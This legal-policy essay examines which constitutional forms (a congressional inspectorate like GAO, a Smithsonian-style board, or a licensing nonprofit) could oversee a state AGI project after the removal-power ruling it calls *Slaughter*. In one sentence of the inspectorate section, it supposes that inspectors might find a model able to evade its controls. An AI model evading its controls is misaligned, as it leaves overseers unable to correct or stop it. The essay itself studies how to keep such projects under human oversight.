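Roughly, the less control the president has over a body, the less it may do to anyone outside Congress. In 1986 independent commissions still held a middle position. Neither Congress nor the president supervised them from day to day, and they could hold some executive power. *Slaughter* has removed most of that middle position. Subject to the exceptions the decision left open, the president must now be able to dismiss the head of any body that gives orders, and Congress must not be able to.

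GAO's role in government contracting comes close to what *Bowsher* forbids. A company that thinks an agency has treated its bid unfairly can protest to GAO, and under a 1984 statute the protest usually pauses the contract while GAO considers it, now for up to 100 days. The Reagan administration thought this gave an agent of Congress control over executive decisions, and told agencies to ignore the pause. In *Ameron v. US Army Corps of Engineers* (1986), a dispute over a construction contract, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the statute. It reconsidered the case after *Bowsher* and upheld the statute again, because the pause was temporary, an agency could override it for urgent reasons, and GAO could only recommend what should happen next. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case without ruling.

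In 1986 Congress agreed to lease Washington's two main airports to a regional authority, on condition that the authority accept a review board of nine members of Congress who could veto its main decisions. Congress's lawyers argued that the members sat as individuals, representing people who used the airports, and that the authority was a creation of Virginia and the District of Columbia. In *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991), the Supreme Court rejected the arrangement by six votes to three. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that if the veto was an executive power, agents of Congress could not hold it, and if it was legislative, Congress had to use it by passing a law.

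Congress then replaced the veto with a power to make recommendations and delay decisions, and an appeals court struck that down too in 1994. This is hard to reconcile with *Ameron*, where the court allowed a delay. The best explanation is probably that an aggrieved bidder starts the delay in a contract case and an executive official can end it, while the review board consisted of legislators who could hold up the authority's decisions themselves.

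*FEC v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1993) went further. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign-finance law, had six voting members appointed by the president. An official from each chamber of Congress also sat on the commission and could speak but not vote. The appeals court in Washington held that their presence alone was unlawful, because Congress must have put them there to influence the commission. On this reasoning, if an AGI project exercised executive power, Congress could not seat even a silent observer on its board.

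### The Library of Congress

Some bodies advise Congress and also regulate the public. The Library of Congress includes the Congressional Research Service, which advises members in confidence, and the Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and helps write binding rules. In 2012 the appeals court in Washington said the Library was undoubtedly part of the executive branch when it exercised its copyright powers. The president appoints the Librarian with the Senate's consent, and the statute does not limit dismissal.

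President Trump dismissed the Librarian, Carla Hayden, in early May 2025, then named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general and one of his former private lawyers, as acting Librarian. *Library of Congress official Trump tried to fire can keep her job* (Fritze, 2026) reports that several Trump loyalists came to the Library with a letter from the president purporting to put them in charge, and that its staff refused to recognise them. Lawrence credits Republican resistance in Congress with stopping the takeover. At about the same time, Elon Musk's cost-cutting group, the Department of Government Efficiency, tried to place a team in GAO (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Tests Congress’ Willingness to Protect Its Own Watchdogs*, 2025), but GAO refused to admit it.

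The president also tried to remove Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office. She had just given Congress a report suggesting that artificial intelligence developers would probably need licences to train models on some copyrighted works. A day later, she received an email dismissing her. Her lawsuit says the president disagreed with the report. Hayden did not contest her own dismissal, but Perlmutter argued that only a Senate-confirmed Librarian could dismiss her and that the president had no authority to install Blanche.

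A district judge declined to keep Shira Perlmutter, the register of copyrights, in office while her case continued. Roll Call's *Appeals court halts firing of Copyright Office head Shira Perlmutter* (2025) reported that an appeals panel reinstated her in September 2025 by two votes to one. Judge Florence Pan compared the dismissal to a president trying to fire a judge's law clerk, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court says nation's top copyright official can keep job for now*. Pan regarded advising Congress as the register's main task. The administration told the Supreme Court that the register performs executive functions, such as meeting foreign governments about copyright, and that Congress may not give such functions to its own officers. It was using the principle in *Bowsher* to bring a congressional adviser under presidential control.

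The Supreme Court waited to act on Perlmutter's case until it had decided *Slaughter* and *Cook*. On 30 June 2026 it left her in office for the time being and said it was not ruling on the merits. In August she told the district judge that the June decisions left her statutory argument intact, while the government said they confirmed the president's authority to remove her (Moreno 2026, *Trump, Copyright Chief Spar Over Justices' Removal Rulings*). Her statutory argument is the safer one for her because a court could accept it without deciding which branch the Copyright Office belongs to.

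Congress may settle that question first. On 8 June 2026 the House passed a bill that would let the president choose the register and congressional leaders choose the Librarian, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Passes Bill to Move Copyright Office to Executive Branch* (2026). The law professor Blake Reid, in *The Copyright Office Leadership Fracas and the Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act*, expects the Copyright Office to become a separate executive office whose register serves a ten-year term. In September the district judge paused Perlmutter's case because the bill could have an "obvious effect" on it (Moreno, *Copyright Chief Firing Fight Paused Over Pending Legislation*, 2026). On 1 October the administration was still asking the appeals court to let it remove her (Lidgett, *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*, 2026).

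Splitting the two functions would remove most of the constitutional difficulty and better protect the rest of the Library. But Congress's principal adviser on copyright would then work for the president, and the next register to report on AI training would know that the president had moved to dismiss Perlmutter after her report.

### Is GAO an executive agency?

In 2023 America First Legal, a conservative group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, requested records from GAO under the Freedom of Information Act, which applies to executive agencies and independent regulators. GAO replied that the Act did not cover it and withheld almost everything. The group sued in 2025, relying on GAO's mixture of functions. It argued that GAO is headed by an executive officer and exercises executive powers.

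The argument had some support in the statutes. Federal personnel law includes GAO in its definition of an "Executive agency", and GAO helps keep a list of contractors barred from federal work. In 1986 *Bowsher* had noted other duties that looked executive, including imposing civil penalties under an energy statute.

In January 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan dismissed *America First Legal Foundation v. U.S. Government Accountability Office*, holding that the Freedom of Information Act's own definition of an agency excludes legislative bodies. She wrote that even if GAO were wrongly using executive power, that would not make it an executive agency, and that the proper course would be a constitutional challenge to the power or to the Comptroller General's protection from dismissal. This leaves room for another lawsuit, and one attacking that protection would be far more dangerous to GAO than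 a request for documents.

GAO's critics also object to its findings on withheld funds. The Washington Examiner's *The GAO's deep state double standard* accuses it of quietly gathering power that does not belong to it. The charge has some merit, because GAO interprets a statute and applies it to facts when it finds that an agency has broken the law, and *Bowsher* treated such work as execution. But GAO's findings do not bind the president, as the deficit report did. The Justice Department's lawyers have long held that the Comptroller General's opinions do not bind the executive branch. In *Institute of Museum and Library Services* (2025), GAO found that a grant-making agency had unlawfully withheld money. The agency had not answered GAO's questions, so GAO relied on sworn testimony, court cases and public spending data.

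*Bureaucracy at the boundary* (O'Connell, 2014) calls bodies like these "boundary" organisations because they do not fit neatly within the executive branch. It explains their design as a bargain between Congress and the president over political control and competence. Neither branch has much control over those near the middle of O'Connell's scale, so an unclear legal position can be part of the bargain rather than a drafting error.

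Such a position is harder to defend against a president who wants to exploit it. The NYU Law Democracy Project's *Insulating Legislative Agencies* (2026) applies O'Connell's idea to GAO, which also borders on the courts because it decides about a thousand contract disputes a year. The essay warns that a president might claim the right to dismiss the Comptroller General by arguing that GAO is just another independent agency with executive tasks.

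Congress could insulate these bodies by removing the president from the appointment process. Lawrence suggests giving Congress sole control of the Comptroller General's nomination, and the R Street Institute's *It's Time to Reform the Appointment Process* argues that *Bowsher* does not prevent this, because the problem in that case was giving executive power to a congressional officer. That argument is correct but incomplete, since Congress would still have to give up the Comptroller General's more executive duties, such as suing over impoundment.

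### A technical body under Congress

Congress could create an AI inspectorate with very good access but no power to give orders. The table applies the cases to tasks legislators might want to assign to the inspectorate.

| Task | Could a body under Congress do it? | Closest authority |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect a site, test a model and publish the results | Yes | *Buckley*; GAO's audits |
| Recommend that a project stop | Yes, if the project may refuse | GAO's contract recommendations |
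| Review a complaint while a project pauses | Probably, if the pause is short and an executive official can end it | *Ameron* |
| Force a shutdown by reporting a failed test | No | *Bowsher* |
| Veto the release of a model | No | The airports case |
| License or fine private developers | No | *Buckley* and *Bowsher* |
| Sit on the board of a body with executive power | No, even without a vote | The NRA case |

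The ban on forced shutdowns would probably frustrate legislators most. They might want a rule that stops a state project as soon as the inspectors find that a model can evade its controls. That rule would have the same fault as the deficit law, because the president would have to act on a finding by an agent of Congress. Congress could instead guarantee a quick vote on the inspectors' report, as it did in the reserve procedure of 1985, but the president could veto a resolution to stop the project.

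Congress could avoid the veto by funding the project for short periods, such as six months at a time. The project would then need a new statute to keep receiving money, and either chamber could decline to pass one after a bad report. The inspectors would not have given anyone orders. This would work only if the president could not pay for the project from another source and a majority in at least one chamber was willing to let the money run out.

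## The Smithsonian Institution: a public trust governed by a mixed board

A federal body can be outside the executive branch without working for Congress. The Smithsonian Institution, which runs 21 museums and galleries and the National Zoo, belongs to none of the three branches, though its governing board includes people from all of them. Chief Justice Roberts, who wrote the opinion in *Slaughter*, chairs the board. Since March 2025 the White House has tried to change what the museums show and who runs them, which provides good evidence of how well this form can resist a determined president.

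### The bequest and the trust

James Smithson, an English scientist who never visited the United States, died in 1829. He left his fortune to a nephew and, if the nephew died childless, to the United States, to found an establishment in Washington for "the increase and diffusion of knowledge". The nephew died childless in 1835, and Congress accepted the gift the next year, then argued for a decade about how to use it. Meanwhile, the Treasury put most of the money, about half a million dollars, into bonds issued by the state of Arkansas, which defaulted. John Quincy Adams, by then a congressman, pressed Congress to replace the lost money. The 1846 Act that created the Smithsonian treated the whole sum as a loan to the Treasury at 6 per cent interest.

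In a trust, one party holds property for a purpose that someone else has set. Here the United States is the trustee, and it carries out Smithson's purpose through the Smithsonian, which is roughly what the term "trust instrumentality" means. The Congressional Research Service's *Smithsonian Institution* (2024) describes the term as one that the Smithsonian and other government bodies sometimes use, and traces the older term, "establishment", to Smithson's will. Neither term protects the Smithsonian from Congress, which reserved the right to amend or repeal the 1846 Act. The trust mainly helps the people who run the Smithsonian, who can answer a politician's demand by citing a purpose they have a duty to serve.

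### Seventeen regents and a Secretary

The Board of Regents governs the Smithsonian. The president fills none of its seats on his own.

| Regents | Who fills the seat | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Chief Justice | Comes with the office | While in office |
| Vice President | Comes with the office | While in office |
| Three senators | Vice President | Rest of the senator's current term |
| Three representatives | Speaker of the House | Two years, renewable |
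| Nine citizens | Joint resolution of Congress | Six years |

Two of the citizens must live in Washington, and the other seven must come from different states. Under the board's bylaws, the regents propose a name when a citizen's seat becomes vacant. The Congressional Research Service's *Smithsonian Institution* (2025) notes that both chambers approved every such appointment by unanimous consent in the previous three Congresses. The president cannot fill a citizen's seat, but he can often keep it empty by vetoing the joint resolution that makes the appointment.

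The regents choose the Secretary, who runs the institution and appoints the museum directors. Under the 1846 Act they may also dismiss the Secretary whenever they think the institution's interests require it. The Secretary therefore has no for-cause protection, and is protected from dismissal by the president only because the president is not the Secretary's employer. The form is interesting after *Slaughter* because it does not rely on the kind of clause the Court struck down. The statute gives nobody an express power to remove a citizen regent before the term ends.

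An old provision might give the president another way to influence the Smithsonian. Its formal members are the president, the vice president, the chief justice and the heads of the executive departments. The law lets them meet, with the president presiding, for the "advice and instruction" of the regents. They have not met in living memory, and they can meet only as the bylaws provide. If a president revived these meetings, he would have appointed nearly all the other members. A charter for an AGI project modeled on the Smithsonian's should omit this provision.

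### How courts and government lawyers classify it

Margaret Dong, an employee of the Smithsonian's Hirshhorn Museum, sued under the Privacy Act of 1974, complaining that her managers had gathered information about her from other people when the Act required them to ask her first. A district judge agreed with her, but the federal appeals court in Washington reversed in *Dong v. Smithsonian Institution* (1997). The Privacy Act applies to agencies as defined in the Freedom of Information Act. The court held that the Smithsonian did not fit that definition because it lacks a government authority's power to make binding decisions and is not an establishment in the executive branch.

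The same court had reached a seemingly opposite answer twenty years earlier. In *Expeditions Unlimited v. Smithsonian Institution* (1977), a salvage company sued for libel over a Smithsonian scientist's letter. The court held that the Smithsonian was a federal agency under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which covers "independent establishments" of the United States. The Act does not allow libel suits against them. In 1997, the year of *Dong*, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that state insurance laws did not apply to the Smithsonian's gift annuities, because the institution was too closely tied to the federal government.

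These answers are consistent because the two laws have different purposes. The tort statute governs when someone can sue the United States for damages, and the United States owns the Smithsonian's main buildings and pays most of its bills. The Privacy Act regulates bodies that exercise government authority over people, which the Smithsonian hardly does. To decide whether the president may dismiss the Secretary, a court would also have to consider the scope of executive power. *Dong* would help the regents in such a case but would not settle that question.

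The Smithsonian would struggle to claim a free-speech right against Congress or the president under the reasoning of *Raven v. Sajet* (2018). The artist Julian Raven sued after Kim Sajet, director of the Smithsonian's National Portrait Gallery, turned down his very large painting of Trump. A federal judge held that the Smithsonian is part of the government for First Amendment purposes, so its choice of pictures is the government's own speech. Under *Dong*, an AGI project built on the Smithsonian model might escape privacy and disclosure laws as well as presidential control, unless Congress expressly applied those laws to it.

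### Money and staff

The Smithsonian receives more than $1 billion a year from Congress, about 62 per cent of its funding, according to ABC News' *Trump admin threatens to cut federal support for Smithsonian*. These figures imply total funding of at least $1.6 billion, with $600 million or more coming from gifts, grants, investments and business profits, which the Smithsonian calls trust funds. Appropriations also pay for about 63 per cent of the staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. These staff are federal employees, and the rest work for the trust.

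A second source of income gives the regents some independence, but it is not enough to run the Smithsonian. When Congress failed to pass a budget in the autumn of 2025, the museums stayed open for less than two weeks on money left over from earlier years and then closed for about a month.

### What the board's structure stopped

On 27 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling Vice President JD Vance, as a regent, to "remove improper ideology" from the Smithsonian. The order could not give Vance more than one of the board's seventeen votes. The Congressional Research Service concluded that only the whole board appeared to have the authority to decide the content of exhibitions. The White House later conceded much of this. The Committee on House Administration Democrats' *The White House Campaign to Seize Control of the Smithsonian* (2026), a partisan report, quotes a White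 House study from the same month as saying that the Smithsonian "is organizationally separate from the executive branch".

That May, Trump announced that he had fired Sajet from the National Portrait Gallery. The Secretary, Lonnie Bunch, said that only he could hire and fire museum directors, and the regents backed Bunch. Sajet kept her job until she resigned a few days later.

The Kennedy Center case suggests that the appointment rules made the difference. The centre, Washington's national theatre and concert hall, is formally part of the Smithsonian but has its own board, and the president appoints most of its members. In February 2025 Trump dismissed 18 of them and appointed allies, and the board then elected him chairman. He could not replace the Smithsonian's regents in this way. Trump lacks the power to select or remove the Smithsonian's leaders at will, according to a Politico passage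 quoted in Schwartz's *Smithsonian head retiring amid Trump pressure*.

By July 2026 the White House still could not rewrite a Smithsonian exhibition. It accused the National Museum of American History of "extreme political activism" in a 162-page study, and Trump then issued a second executive order. The order gives instructions only to executive officials (Federal Register, 2026). Because Trump did not control the museum's labels, he directed the Interior Department to put up signs on the pavements outside, which the National Park Service maintains, warning visitors about the museum's contents.

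The signs had not gone up by early September, according to *Trump administration threatens to cut off agencies ties to Smithsonian* (Wang and Diamond, 2026). Meanwhile, the two senators who lead the Senate Interior Appropriations Subcommittee, one from each party, had asked the department what the signs would say, who was writing them and which budget would pay for them (Senate Interior Appropriations Subcommittee, 2026). Lisa Murkowski, the Republican chair, also helps decide the department's funding.

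### What pressure achieved without a dismissal

The Smithsonian began yielding to President Trump before anyone had threatened its leaders. In January 2025 Trump froze hiring in the executive branch and ordered it to end its diversity programmes. The Smithsonian arguably did not have to comply with either order, but it soon froze its own federal hiring and closed its diversity office.

Sajet then resigned, saying that her presence had become a distraction. This gave Trump the vacancy he wanted, although he had no power to create it. While the regents were defending Bunch's authority over staff, they also told him to set out their expectations for the museums' content, and within days the Smithsonian issued a revised policy requiring content to be non-partisan and balanced. The Committee on House Administration Democrats present this as proof that the institution can correct itself. The policy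 may be good, but its timing suggests that the regents also hoped to satisfy the White House.

In August 2025 the administration asked eight museums for exhibition texts, plans and internal guidelines. The White House's *Letter to the Smithsonian* (2025) also proposed site visits and "voluntary" interviews with curators. The Smithsonian sent some material in September and then very little for three months. On 18 December, budget director Russell Vought and domestic policy chief Vince Haley sent a second letter. This *Letter to the Smithsonian* (2025) claimed that the Smithsonian could spend its apportioned funds, the money released to it by the budget office, only in ways consistent with Trump's order and the document request. In January, Farfan's *Smithsonian Complies With Trump's Documents Request* (2026) reported that the Smithsonian had handed over wall texts and other materials.

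The legal basis for the threat was weak. Congress appropriates the Smithsonian's money, and an executive who withholds it because he dislikes an exhibition risks the kind of impoundment finding that GAO has already made against Vought's office. But the regents would have had to run the museums without the withheld money while they waited for a ruling. The Smithsonian handed over documents and kept its appropriation, and Bunch continued to insist that the Smithsonian alone decided what went on display.

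It is harder to tell how much the exhibitions changed. In January 2026 the National Portrait Gallery replaced its photograph of Trump with one by a White House photographer and removed a biographical label that mentioned his two impeachments. Fortune (2026) reported that a White House spokesman did not answer when asked whether anyone there had requested the new label. The American History museum had removed a reference to the same impeachments in the summer of 2025, and restored one in August after the press noticed. The New Republic's *First Black Smithsonian Head to Retire as Fight With Trump Ramps Up* attributes the removal to direct White House pressure, but the Smithsonian denied that any official had asked for it. Shanita Brackett, who runs the African American history museum, has said that her museum changed no exhibitions, according to the Associated Press's *Shanita Brackett is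 named director of the Smithsonian’s African American museum* (2026). The changes were probably few, since the White House would hardly have published 162 pages of complaints in July 2026 if it had already got what it wanted.

On 28 August 2026 Haley and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum bypassed Bunch and wrote to the regents. They said that executive agencies could not "in good conscience" go on supporting the Smithsonian "under current leadership" with help such as artefact loans, procurement assistance and discretionary grants. Eleven days later Bunch announced that he would retire at the end of the year. He denied that anyone had forced him out, and at 73, with nearly 38 years of service, he could have chosen to retire without pressure. Representative Steny Hoyer, a Democrat, nonetheless called him the administration's "latest casualty", according to Fox 5 DC's *Smithsonian secretary announces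 retirement amid White House pressure*. Whatever Bunch's reasons, the administration will deal with a new Secretary, and candidates for the job have seen how it treated Bunch.

The board has also begun to shrink. Two citizen regents, John Fahey and Risa Lavizzo-Mourey, left on 2 March 2026 and had not been replaced a month later, according to updown.ru's *Trump’s Desire to Control the Smithsonian Institution Extends to Its Board Members* (2026), which summarises New York Times reporting. The regents had reportedly chosen successors the year before, but Briefly's *Smithsonian's governing body quietly losing members* says the names never reached Congress. The board can still work, because eight regents make a quorum. But the law does not reserve any of the six congressional seats for the minority party. If a president had allies in all six and his vice president in a seventh seat, he would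 need two citizen regents to control a full board, but only one while two citizen seats were empty. The Democrats' victory in November makes this unlikely for now, because a Democratic Speaker will choose the three House members of the board from January. The victory also makes the vacancies harder to fill, since Trump can veto any citizen that Congress approves. Congress could have avoided much of this by letting regents stay until their successors took office.

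At the start of December 2026 the regents still governed the Smithsonian. On 3 December the institution made Brackett's position permanent, and Bunch was due to leave at the end of the month. The board's chair, Franklin Raines, had promised an acting Secretary and a national search, according to the Chicago Crusader's *Bunch Retires Amid Mounting Pressure from White House*. In November a commuter had photographed a 25-point plan for the American History museum on a Trump aide's laptop. The plan included firing the director, Anthea Hartig, and a dozen other senior staff, according to The UnPopulist's *Trump’s White House Has Drafted a Plan to Undermine the Smithsonian’s Independence*. The White House cannot carry out those firings without the Secretary or the regents, so the regents' choice of Bunch's successor matters more than any of the letters.

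### Regulatory and military work

The Smithsonian has never had the kind of power over outsiders that would test its form in court. The Congressional Research Service notes that it carries out no government programme beyond regulating its own buildings and the federal property assigned to it. If Congress let the regents license or fine AI developers, six legislators would be helping to exercise executive power, which the airports and NRA cases rule out. Removing the legislators would not be enough, because Congress also appoints the citizen regents, and it cannot appoint officers with significant federal authority. The president would have to appoint their replacements with the Senate's consent and, after *Slaughter*, could dismiss them at will, which would make the board an ordinary commission.

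Because the Constitution makes the president commander in chief, a board could not command forces or overrule him on the use of a weapon. It could do research for the armed forces, as the Smithsonian has. Samuel Langley, its third Secretary, received $50,000 from the War Department to build a piloted aircraft, which fell into the Potomac in 1903. In the 1960s the Army's biological-warfare laboratories paid Smithsonian scientists to survey birds on Pacific islands. In both cases the Army was a customer, so it could stop paying for the work but could not dismiss anyone at the Smithsonian.

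A research-only AGI project would fit this form fairly well. Its regents could hold the model weights and refuse to let an agency use them, much as a museum may refuse to lend a painting. The comparison would be weaker for a model that could break into foreign networks or design weapons, and government lawyers would argue that nobody may withhold it from the commander in chief.

The project would also depend on the executive for far more than a museum does, because it would need classified warnings about foreign spies, protection for its sites and security clearances for its staff. A president who could not dismiss the director could still have her clearance revoked, which would leave her in office but without access to her own laboratory. Courts rarely review the merits of such decisions.

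## When a private body counts as government, and when it may hold public power

The Smithsonian's regents have almost no power over anyone outside their museums. Congress has given much more power to some corporations it calls private, including one that can fine racehorse trainers and ban them from the sport. The Constitution's rules on appointing and dismissing officers do not cover the directors of a genuinely private company, so the president has no right to fire them. But courts decide for themselves whether such a body is private, and they limit the power even a private body may hold.

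### Amtrak and the value of a label

Michael Lebron made billboard displays about public issues, and Amtrak, the national passenger railway, refused to show one of them because it was political. Lebron sued under the First Amendment, which restricts the government but not private companies. In the 1970 statute creating Amtrak, Congress had written that the railway "will not be an agency or establishment of the United States Government", and the appeals court ruled for Amtrak.

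Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for eight justices in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), reversed that ruling. He held that a corporation is part of the government if the government creates it by special law to further governmental objectives and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. Congress's label still determines matters that Congress controls, such as whether the Administrative Procedure Act applies to Amtrak, but not whether Amtrak must respect citizens' constitutional rights. Otherwise, any government could escape the Constitution by setting up a company.

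Scalia's ruling concerned free speech, and the Supreme Court extended it to regulatory power in *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015). Congress had told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration, an executive agency, to write punctuality standards together. Amtrak uses track that belongs to freight railways, and the standards limited the delay those railways could cause to 900 minutes per 10,000 train-miles. If a passenger service ran on time less than 80 per cent of the time for two quarters in a row, a federal board could investigate and make a freight railway pay damages to Amtrak. The freight railways objected that Congress had let a private company regulate its own industry. An appeals court agreed, relying on the statute's description of Amtrak.

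In an opinion reproduced by FindLaw, Justice Anthony Kennedy held instead that "the practical reality of federal control and supervision" counted for more than Amtrak's label. The Secretary of Transportation held all of the railway's preferred stock and most of its common stock, and sat on its nine-member board. The US president appointed seven more directors with the Senate's consent, and those eight chose Amtrak's president. The executive branch considered the appointed directors dismissible by the US president at will. Congress limited the directors' pay, required Amtrak to keep a route between Louisiana and Florida, and had given it more than $41 billion over 43 years.

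Amtrak therefore had to satisfy the rules that bind government bodies, rather than defend itself as a private company with government power. In 2016, after the case returned to the appeals court, the judges held that a railway with its own commercial interests could not regulate its competitors, even as part of the government. They also objected to a clause that let an arbitrator settle disagreements between Amtrak and the agency. In 2018 they struck out only that clause and let the rest stand, because without it the agency could refuse anything Amtrak proposed.

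A recent ruling on the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority reached the opposite result. This nonprofit writes and enforces national rules on doping and racetrack safety, under a 2020 statute that subjects it to FTC oversight. A Texas racetrack company argued that its directors were officers of the United States who had not been properly appointed. The federal appeals court in New Orleans rejected that argument in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), in an opinion by Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan. The authority's founders had incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress passed the statute, and its own nominating committee selects the directors. Duncan also held that the founders had not created it for governmental objectives, which is harder to believe because it received nationwide regulatory powers so soon afterward. But the government appoints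 none of the directors, and under *Lebron* that was probably enough to reject the company's argument.

The racetrack company had proposed a different test, under which anyone with significant and continuing authority under federal law is an officer, wherever they work. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had reasoned similarly in 2007. Duncan answered that only the Supreme Court could replace *Lebron*. If the Court replaced it with the company's test, a private charter would no longer keep directors who regulate other people from being officers.

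### Private bodies with government power

The racetrack company also warned that under *Lebron* the government could hand all its power to private corporations and avoid the rules on appointments. Duncan replied that this is prevented by the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars a private body from holding final governmental power over others without supervision by a public agency.

The modern cases began with a 1935 coal statute. It let producers of two-thirds of the country's coal agree on maximum working hours with representatives of most of the miners, and the agreement then bound every other mine. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck this down because Congress had given power to people whose interests "may be and often are adverse" to those of their competitors. Congress then passed a new statute that let boards of producers propose minimum prices, which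 a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld it in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers were now only helping the commission.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) applied the same distinction to the Universal Service Administrative Company, a private body that helps the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) run a fund for telephone and internet services. Telecom companies pay into the fund, and the FCC uses the private company's forecasts to work out what they owe. The Supreme Court found that the company did arithmetic and made no policy, that the FCC appointed its board and approved its budget, and that its forecasts had no legal or practical effect until the FCC accepted them. The Court held that an agency may take recommendations from private parties as long as it keeps the power to decide.

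Lawsuits over horseracing rules have tested how much government supervision a private body needs. At first, the FTC had to approve any rule the racing authority proposed that was consistent with the statute. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it could not question the authority's policy. The New Orleans court held this arrangement unlawful in 2022, and Congress quickly gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking power have upheld it, according to *Off to the Races* (2026), an account of the litigation by the law firm FBT Gibbons. The FTC still does not appoint the authority's directors or approve its budget, but Duncan thought those powers mattered much less than the final say over the rules.

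The courts disagree about the authority's enforcement powers, which include opening investigations, demanding records, searching premises, imposing fines and asking a court to stop rule violations. By June 2026 the authority had published more than 3,300 enforcement rulings. In one case, investigators searched a vet's trailer and found two buckets of a newly banned substance that he had forgotten to remove. He was fined $5,000 and lost the right to practise for 14 months, and the FTC declined to review the penalty.

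Duncan held the enforcement powers unlawful. The FTC can review a fine only after the authority has investigated, searched, charged and punished, and the penalty takes effect in the meantime unless someone suspends it. The FTC has no role in the authority's lawsuits. He compared the arrangement to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers. Everyone would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the law, even if the police reviewed the fines later.

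The appeals court in Cincinnati had upheld the same powers in December 2025. It relied on the FTC's fresh review of every penalty and on the agency's power to make rules restraining the authority's investigations. Duncan objected that Congress had given the enforcement work to the authority by statute, and an agency cannot reassign it by rule. He seems right about the lawsuits, and *Consumers' Research* supports him, because the forecasts in that case had no effect until the FCC approved them. But the Cincinnati court's position is stronger than he allows in one respect, because the challengers wanted the provisions struck down in every application and so had to show that the FTC could never supervise enforcement adequately.

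Only the Supreme Court can settle this disagreement. On 15 May 2026, Oklahoma and other states petitioned it to review the Cincinnati ruling, according to the Court's docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority responded on 28 August, according to its *Certificate of Compliance* (2026). The New Orleans court put its ruling on hold, so the authority could keep working in most of that court's territory.

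The racing authority has defended itself by pointing to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Duncan found that the SEC has much stronger control over FINRA than the FTC has over the racing authority. The SEC can investigate brokers itself, take over enforcement from FINRA, remove FINRA's directors for cause, or withdraw FINRA's regulatory role entirely. The FTC has none of these powers over the racing authority, and only the authority's own board can remove its directors.

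Even FINRA has lost a preliminary ruling on its power to expel members. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), it sought to expel a brokerage that it accused of ignoring an earlier order. A brokerage generally cannot trade with the public unless it belongs to FINRA, so expulsion might have destroyed Alpine before the SEC looked at the case. The federal appeals court in Washington held that Alpine would probably succeed in showing that expulsion without prior SEC review was unlawful. It let FINRA's hearing go ahead but barred the expulsion until the SEC had a chance to review it. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025. Because the ruling was preliminary and concerned expulsion, FINRA's ordinary fines remain less open to challenge.

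The coal cases were meant to keep private businesses under public control. Since the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*, the doctrine also tends to put them under the president's control, because he can dismiss the heads of the agencies that must supervise them.

### A nonprofit that licenses AI training runs

Suppose Congress forbids anyone to train a very large AI model without a licence, and asks a nonprofit with nine directors to issue the licences. After *Slaughter*, a court would very likely treat refusing a licence as an exercise of executive power. In the table, Congress creates the nonprofit by statute in every case where public officials appoint its directors. In the other cases, private founders incorporate it under state law and the government has no say in who sits on the board.

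| Who appoints the directors | Who has the final word on a licence | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The president appoints at least five, with the Senate's consent | The directors | Part of the government; the president can dismiss its leaders at will |
| A department head appoints all nine | The directors | Part of the government; the appointments are unlawful |
| A department head appoints all nine | The department head | Part of the government; the directors are inferior officers who may have some protection from dismissal |
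| Congressional leaders appoint all nine | The directors | Part of the government; the directors may not hold the licensing power |
| The directors choose their successors | The directors | Private; the licensing power is unlawful |
| The directors choose their successors | The directors, with agency review afterwards | Private; the courts disagree |
| The directors choose their successors | The directors and an agency, which must both agree | Private; the directors' veto is probably unlawful |
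| The directors choose their successors | An agency, before any decision takes effect | Private; the nonprofit survives as an adviser |

Under *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the department head cannot appoint the directors if they have the final word on licensing decisions. The Supreme Court held that patent judges could issue decisions that no superior could review only if the president had appointed them with the Senate's consent. Letting the department head overturn licensing decisions solves that problem, but a president who wants a licence granted can then pressure the department head.

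Legislators might try to avoid these results with a mixed board on which the president appoints four directors and the other five choose their own successors. The president would then lack the majority that *Lebron* requires, but a court might still follow Kennedy and find the nonprofit governmental if the state owned its assets and paid most of its bills. The directors would not have secure control over licences in either case, because they could not make the final decisions if the nonprofit was private, and the five who choose their own successors would lack a valid appointment if it was governmental.

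Requiring both the nonprofit and an agency to agree is the most attractive variant, because the president could not then obtain a licence just by pressuring the agency. *Currin v. Wallace* (1939) offers some precedent for a private veto. In that case, the Supreme Court let Congress make a tobacco inspection scheme depend on a vote of the growers in each market. But those growers were voting on rules for their own market, while the nonprofit would be deciding whether somebody else could train a model. The appeals court in the Amtrak case originally objected to joint authority because a private partner could block the agency. The Supreme Court set that decision aside because Amtrak was not private, but Duncan considers the appeals court's reasoning on private bodies sound.

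As an adviser, the nonprofit might still have a lot of influence. If it employed most of the people who understood the models, the agency would usually follow its advice, and *Consumers' Research* does not require an agency to reject some recommendations to show that it is independent. Congress could also make the agency publish the nonprofit's recommendation and explain any departure from it. A president could still order the agency to license a dangerous model, though the disclosure would embarrass him.

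### Owning and refusing

A private nonprofit needs no government power to buy computers, employ researchers, train a model or keep the weights in its own building, so the private nondelegation doctrine doesn't restrict any of this. The nonprofit could also test other companies' models with their consent and certify those that passed. Cloud companies might then rent computers only to certified developers, which would give the certificate some of the force of a licence. If the cloud companies agreed among themselves to do this, a developer they refused could sue them under competition law.

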